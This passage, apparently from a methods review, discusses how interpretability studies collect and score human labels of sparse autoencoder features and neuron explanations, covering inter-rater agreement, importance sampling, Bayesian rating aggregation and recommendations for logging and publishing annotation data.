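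*Jumping Ahead* used a similar plan with 81 autoencoders, for a total of 405 ratings. It does not report inter-rater agreement. Its confidence intervals treat the ratings as independent, although each person supplied 81. If some raters were more lenient than others, the intervals for the overall share of interpretable features would be too narrow. Differences in leniency should affect the comparison between designs less, because every rater judged the same number of features from each design.

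Two people can also look at every feature and still produce only one label per feature. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, the two raters inspected the features together. Discussion may catch mistakes, but it leaves no record of what each rater thought independently. If both raters write down a label before they talk, the researcher can measure their agreement and still get a joint label.

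In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowd workers described each feature and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons and 52.8 for randomly chosen autoencoder features. The paper warns that the choice of annotators affected the results, and that a truly random sample of people would probably have varied more. Assigning activations at random makes the activations representative, but it doesn't make the annotators a representative sample of people.

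### Studies in which everyone labels the same small set

More recent studies have had several people judge the same features, usually to check an automated system. Liu and colleagues gave two researchers the same 40 features and hid the system's scores and the other researcher's labels from each of them. Because both researchers were assigned every feature, no labels are missing due to assignment, and the scores describe all 40 features.

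However, the researchers chose those 40 to cover different layers and a range of low, middle and high system scores, rather than drawing a simple random sample. Because 200 of the 250 features in the main experiment passed all the system's tests, the chosen sample probably contains more poor explanations than a random one would, which can raise kappa. If the two people had agreed on pass-or-fail decisions just as often in a sample where each passed 85% of the explanations, kappa would have been 0.71 rather than 0.826.

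The sample may instead have lowered their 70% agreement about how a feature's inputs relate to its outputs. The paper's main analysis uses those labels only for features whose input and output descriptions had both passed, but the two researchers also labelled features that had failed. They may have agreed more often on the features that passed, which are the ones the paper's conclusions depend on. Publishing separate scores for the two groups would allow a comparison, but 40 features are too few to divide into groups of a useful size.

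A study with only two annotators has only one pair to compare, so it can show that those two people agree, but not how much agreement would vary if other researchers took their place.

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three people each work on the same 30 features (called "latents" in the paper). For every feature, each person read passages that activated it, wrote a one-sentence explanation, and used the explanation to predict which of 15 new passages would activate it, for a total of 450 predictions per person. The test was meant to check whether a language model, GPT-5-mini, could stand in for human judges, so the paper's summary of the test compares each person with the model rather than with the other people.

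| Person | Predictions matching GPT-5-mini | Correlation with its scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 0.86 |

These figures put a lower limit on agreement between the people, assuming that all three judged the same passages. Persons 1, 2 and 3 differed from the model on about 10, 15 and 11 of the 450 predictions. When two people gave different yes-or-no answers, one of them must have differed from the model, so persons 2 and 3 disagreed on at most about 26 predictions and agreed on at least 94%. The limit is higher for the other two pairs. These limits aren't corrected for chance, and many of the passages may have been easy to rule out.

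The task also lets us compare free-text names without measuring how similar the words are. If one person writes "round things" and another writes "circular shapes", they should pick the same new passages. But someone who sees no pattern in a feature can answer that none of the passages will activate it, and the table will record 15 confident predictions instead of a skip.

### Oikarinen and colleagues' evaluation of neuron explanations

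The studies above involve at most a few hundred features. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) worked out how to spread a limited number of crowd ratings over 1,000 machine-written explanations of units in image networks. Mechanical Turk workers saw an explanation with 15 images and selected the images that contained the thing it named.

An explanation scores well if the unit responds strongly to images that contain the named thing and weakly to the rest. The researchers measure this by correlating the unit's activations with whether the thing is present across 50,000 images. Earlier evaluations typically showed people only the images that activated a unit most, so they couldn't detect when a unit called "dog" failed to respond to half of all dogs. But labelling all 50,000 images would cost about $600 per explanation, and about $1 million for a few thousand units.

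**Choosing the images.** A random sample of images is unbiased but wasteful. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, 180 random images will usually contain none of them. The images that matter most are those that contribute most to the correlation, so the ideal chance of choosing image x is

q*(x) ∝ |a(x) × c(x)|

Here a is the unit's activation and c is the presence of the concept, both measured relative to their averages. Nobody knows c before the study, so the researchers estimate it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They call the method model-guided importance sampling, and it draws images from a mixture:

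q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

where p is the chance under plain random sampling. Each chosen image then counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x).

This is inverse probability weighting with known probabilities. A fifth of the mixture is plain random sampling, so every image has some chance of being chosen and no weight can exceed 5. This avoids the unstable weights described in the last section. Kim and colleagues could have corrected for the software's selection of features in their study in the same way if the software had given every feature some chance of being chosen and recorded that chance.

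The method needed about one-thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy, but the reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per unit, the average relative error fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts where SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was still about 27%.

**Combining the ratings.** The researchers estimated that a worker's judgement of an image was wrong about 23% of the time. When a concept is rare, most apparent sightings are then mistakes. Bayesian rating aggregation allows for this by starting from a prior probability that the concept is present and updating it with each rating:

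P(present | ratings) = P(ratings | present) × prior / P(ratings)

If a concept has a prior of 5% and two of three workers say it is present, the probability that it is present is only 15%, although a majority vote would accept it. If all three say so, the probability is 66%. The prior can also come from SigLIP. With a SigLIP prior of 50%, two votes out of three raise the probability to 77%.

This is a simpler relative of the Dawid–Skene model, with one error rate for everyone instead of an error table for each annotator. It cut the number of ratings needed per image about threefold. Together, the two methods cut the cost about 40-fold, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. In 2025, the researchers had estimated larger savings, about 30-fold from choosing images and fivefold from combining ratings.

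They tested the methods on ten units, with 600 images per unit and nine workers per image, using the images' existing category labels as the correct answers. The best number of workers per image increased with the budget, since a small budget was better spent on more images than on more ratings of each image. For the main study they used 180 images per explanation and three workers per image. At $0.004 per rating, each explanation cost $2.16.

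The main study covered 100 units in each of two networks, with explanations from five methods. Linear Explanations came first in both networks, though its average correlation was only about 0.2. The SigLIP prior may have favoured this method, because it used SigLIP to choose its explanations. It still came first with the 5% prior, but in one network its lead over the runner-up was small enough to be due to chance.

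### How well the crowd workers agreed

Oikarinen and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

| Raters and task | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers, ten test units | 0.395 |
| Crowd workers, main study, ResNet-50 | 0.274 |
| Crowd workers, main study, ViT-B-16 | 0.191 |
| Three of the researchers, ten test units | 0.774 |

The researchers agreed with each other far more than the crowd workers did on the same ten units, so much of the crowd's disagreement probably came from carelessness or misunderstanding rather than from the images. But the three researchers are colleagues and may share an idea of what counts as present, so agreement among outside experts might be lower than 0.774. Some explanations in the main study, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were impossible to apply consistently.

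These kappas describe the images that workers saw. In the main study, the sampling favoured images likely to contain the concept, and kappa depends on how common the concept is. If each worker is wrong 23% of the time, independently of the others, kappa is 0.29 when half the images contain the concept but 0.07 when 5% do. Kappa would probably have been lower on randomly chosen images. Weighting the ratings by p(x)/q(x) before calculating kappa would give an estimate for those images.

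The same calculation raises a doubt about the error model. If workers make mistakes independently at a single rate of 23%, kappa can't exceed (1 − 2 × 0.23)² = 0.29, yet the workers in the ten-unit test reached 0.395. They may have tended to err on the same images, in which case three matching votes are weaker evidence than the formula assumes. Alternatively, false sightings may have been more common than misses. The researchers tried letting the error rate vary from image to image, but this gave slightly worse results, perhaps because nine ratings are too few to estimate each image's rate.

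The overlap between any two crowd workers was probably small, as in the balanced design, so the pooled kappas are more trustworthy than a score for any one pair would be. Every image had the same number of ratings, so there was no need to choose weights. But workers only ticked the images that showed the concept, so an unticked image could mean that the worker judged the concept absent, wasn't sure, or never looked. Asking for "yes", "no" or "can't tell" on each image would distinguish these cases but would take more clicks.

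### What to record during labelling

A label table with one column per annotator cannot record why a cell is blank. It is better to keep a log with one row for each activation assigned to each annotator, and build the label table from that log.

| Activation | Annotator | Place in list | Outcome | Label or reason | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 407 | A | 1 | Labelled | wing | 6 |
| 407 | B | 14 | Skipped | looks like noise | 9 |
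| 519 | A | 2 | Skipped | too few similar highlights | 12 |
| 519 | C | 20 | Not reached | | |

B has no row for activation 519 because B never received it, which distinguishes that blank from A's skip and C's lack of time.

The software can fill in everything except the label and the reason for a skip. Annotators should be able to give that reason with one click, because they will guess a label instead if guessing is faster. They should choose from a short list fixed before labelling starts: the highlight looks like noise, it shows several unrelated things, no available label fits, there are too few similar highlights to make a group, or the annotator lacks the expertise.

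Each annotator should see the activations in a separate random order, so that the ones they don't reach are a random sample of their batch. If software chooses the activations, the log should also record the probability of each choice.

The log should also include labels that the researcher removes or corrects, marked as removed or changed and with their original wording. It should include any guesses from follow-up sampling, marked as guesses.

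### What to publish

The raw log, with codes in place of annotators' names, is the most useful thing to publish because readers can then choose their own coefficient and treatment of blanks. The report should also give the cutoff for significant activations, the rule for assigning them, and whether the annotators were authors of the study, colleagues or paid workers. It should state whether annotators could see a system's suggestions or each other's labels.

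One small table can show both coverage and overlap. In this invented example, three annotators received the same 60 activations. The diagonal shows how many each person labelled, and each other cell shows how many labels matched out of the activations that both people labelled.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 of 60 | 38 of 45 | 24 of 31 |
| B | | 50 of 60 | 22 of 30 |
| C | | | 35 of 60 |

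C labelled far fewer activations than the others. C's scores of 0.77 and 0.73 are each based on about 30 activations, while A and B's score of 0.84 is based on 45. If a study publishes only the average of the three scores, 0.78, readers can't tell that one annotator left 25 activations blank.

With dozens of crowd workers, a full table of pairwise overlaps is too large to print. The smallest, median and largest overlaps are enough, along with the number of activations that received no labels, one label, two labels and so on. Where batches differ, each annotator's coverage needs two figures, the share they labelled of all significant activations and the share they labelled of those in their batch. In the balanced design above, an annotator who skips nothing labels a third of all the activations and their whole batch. An annotator who receives all 60 and skips 40 also labels a third of all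 the activations, but only a third of their batch.
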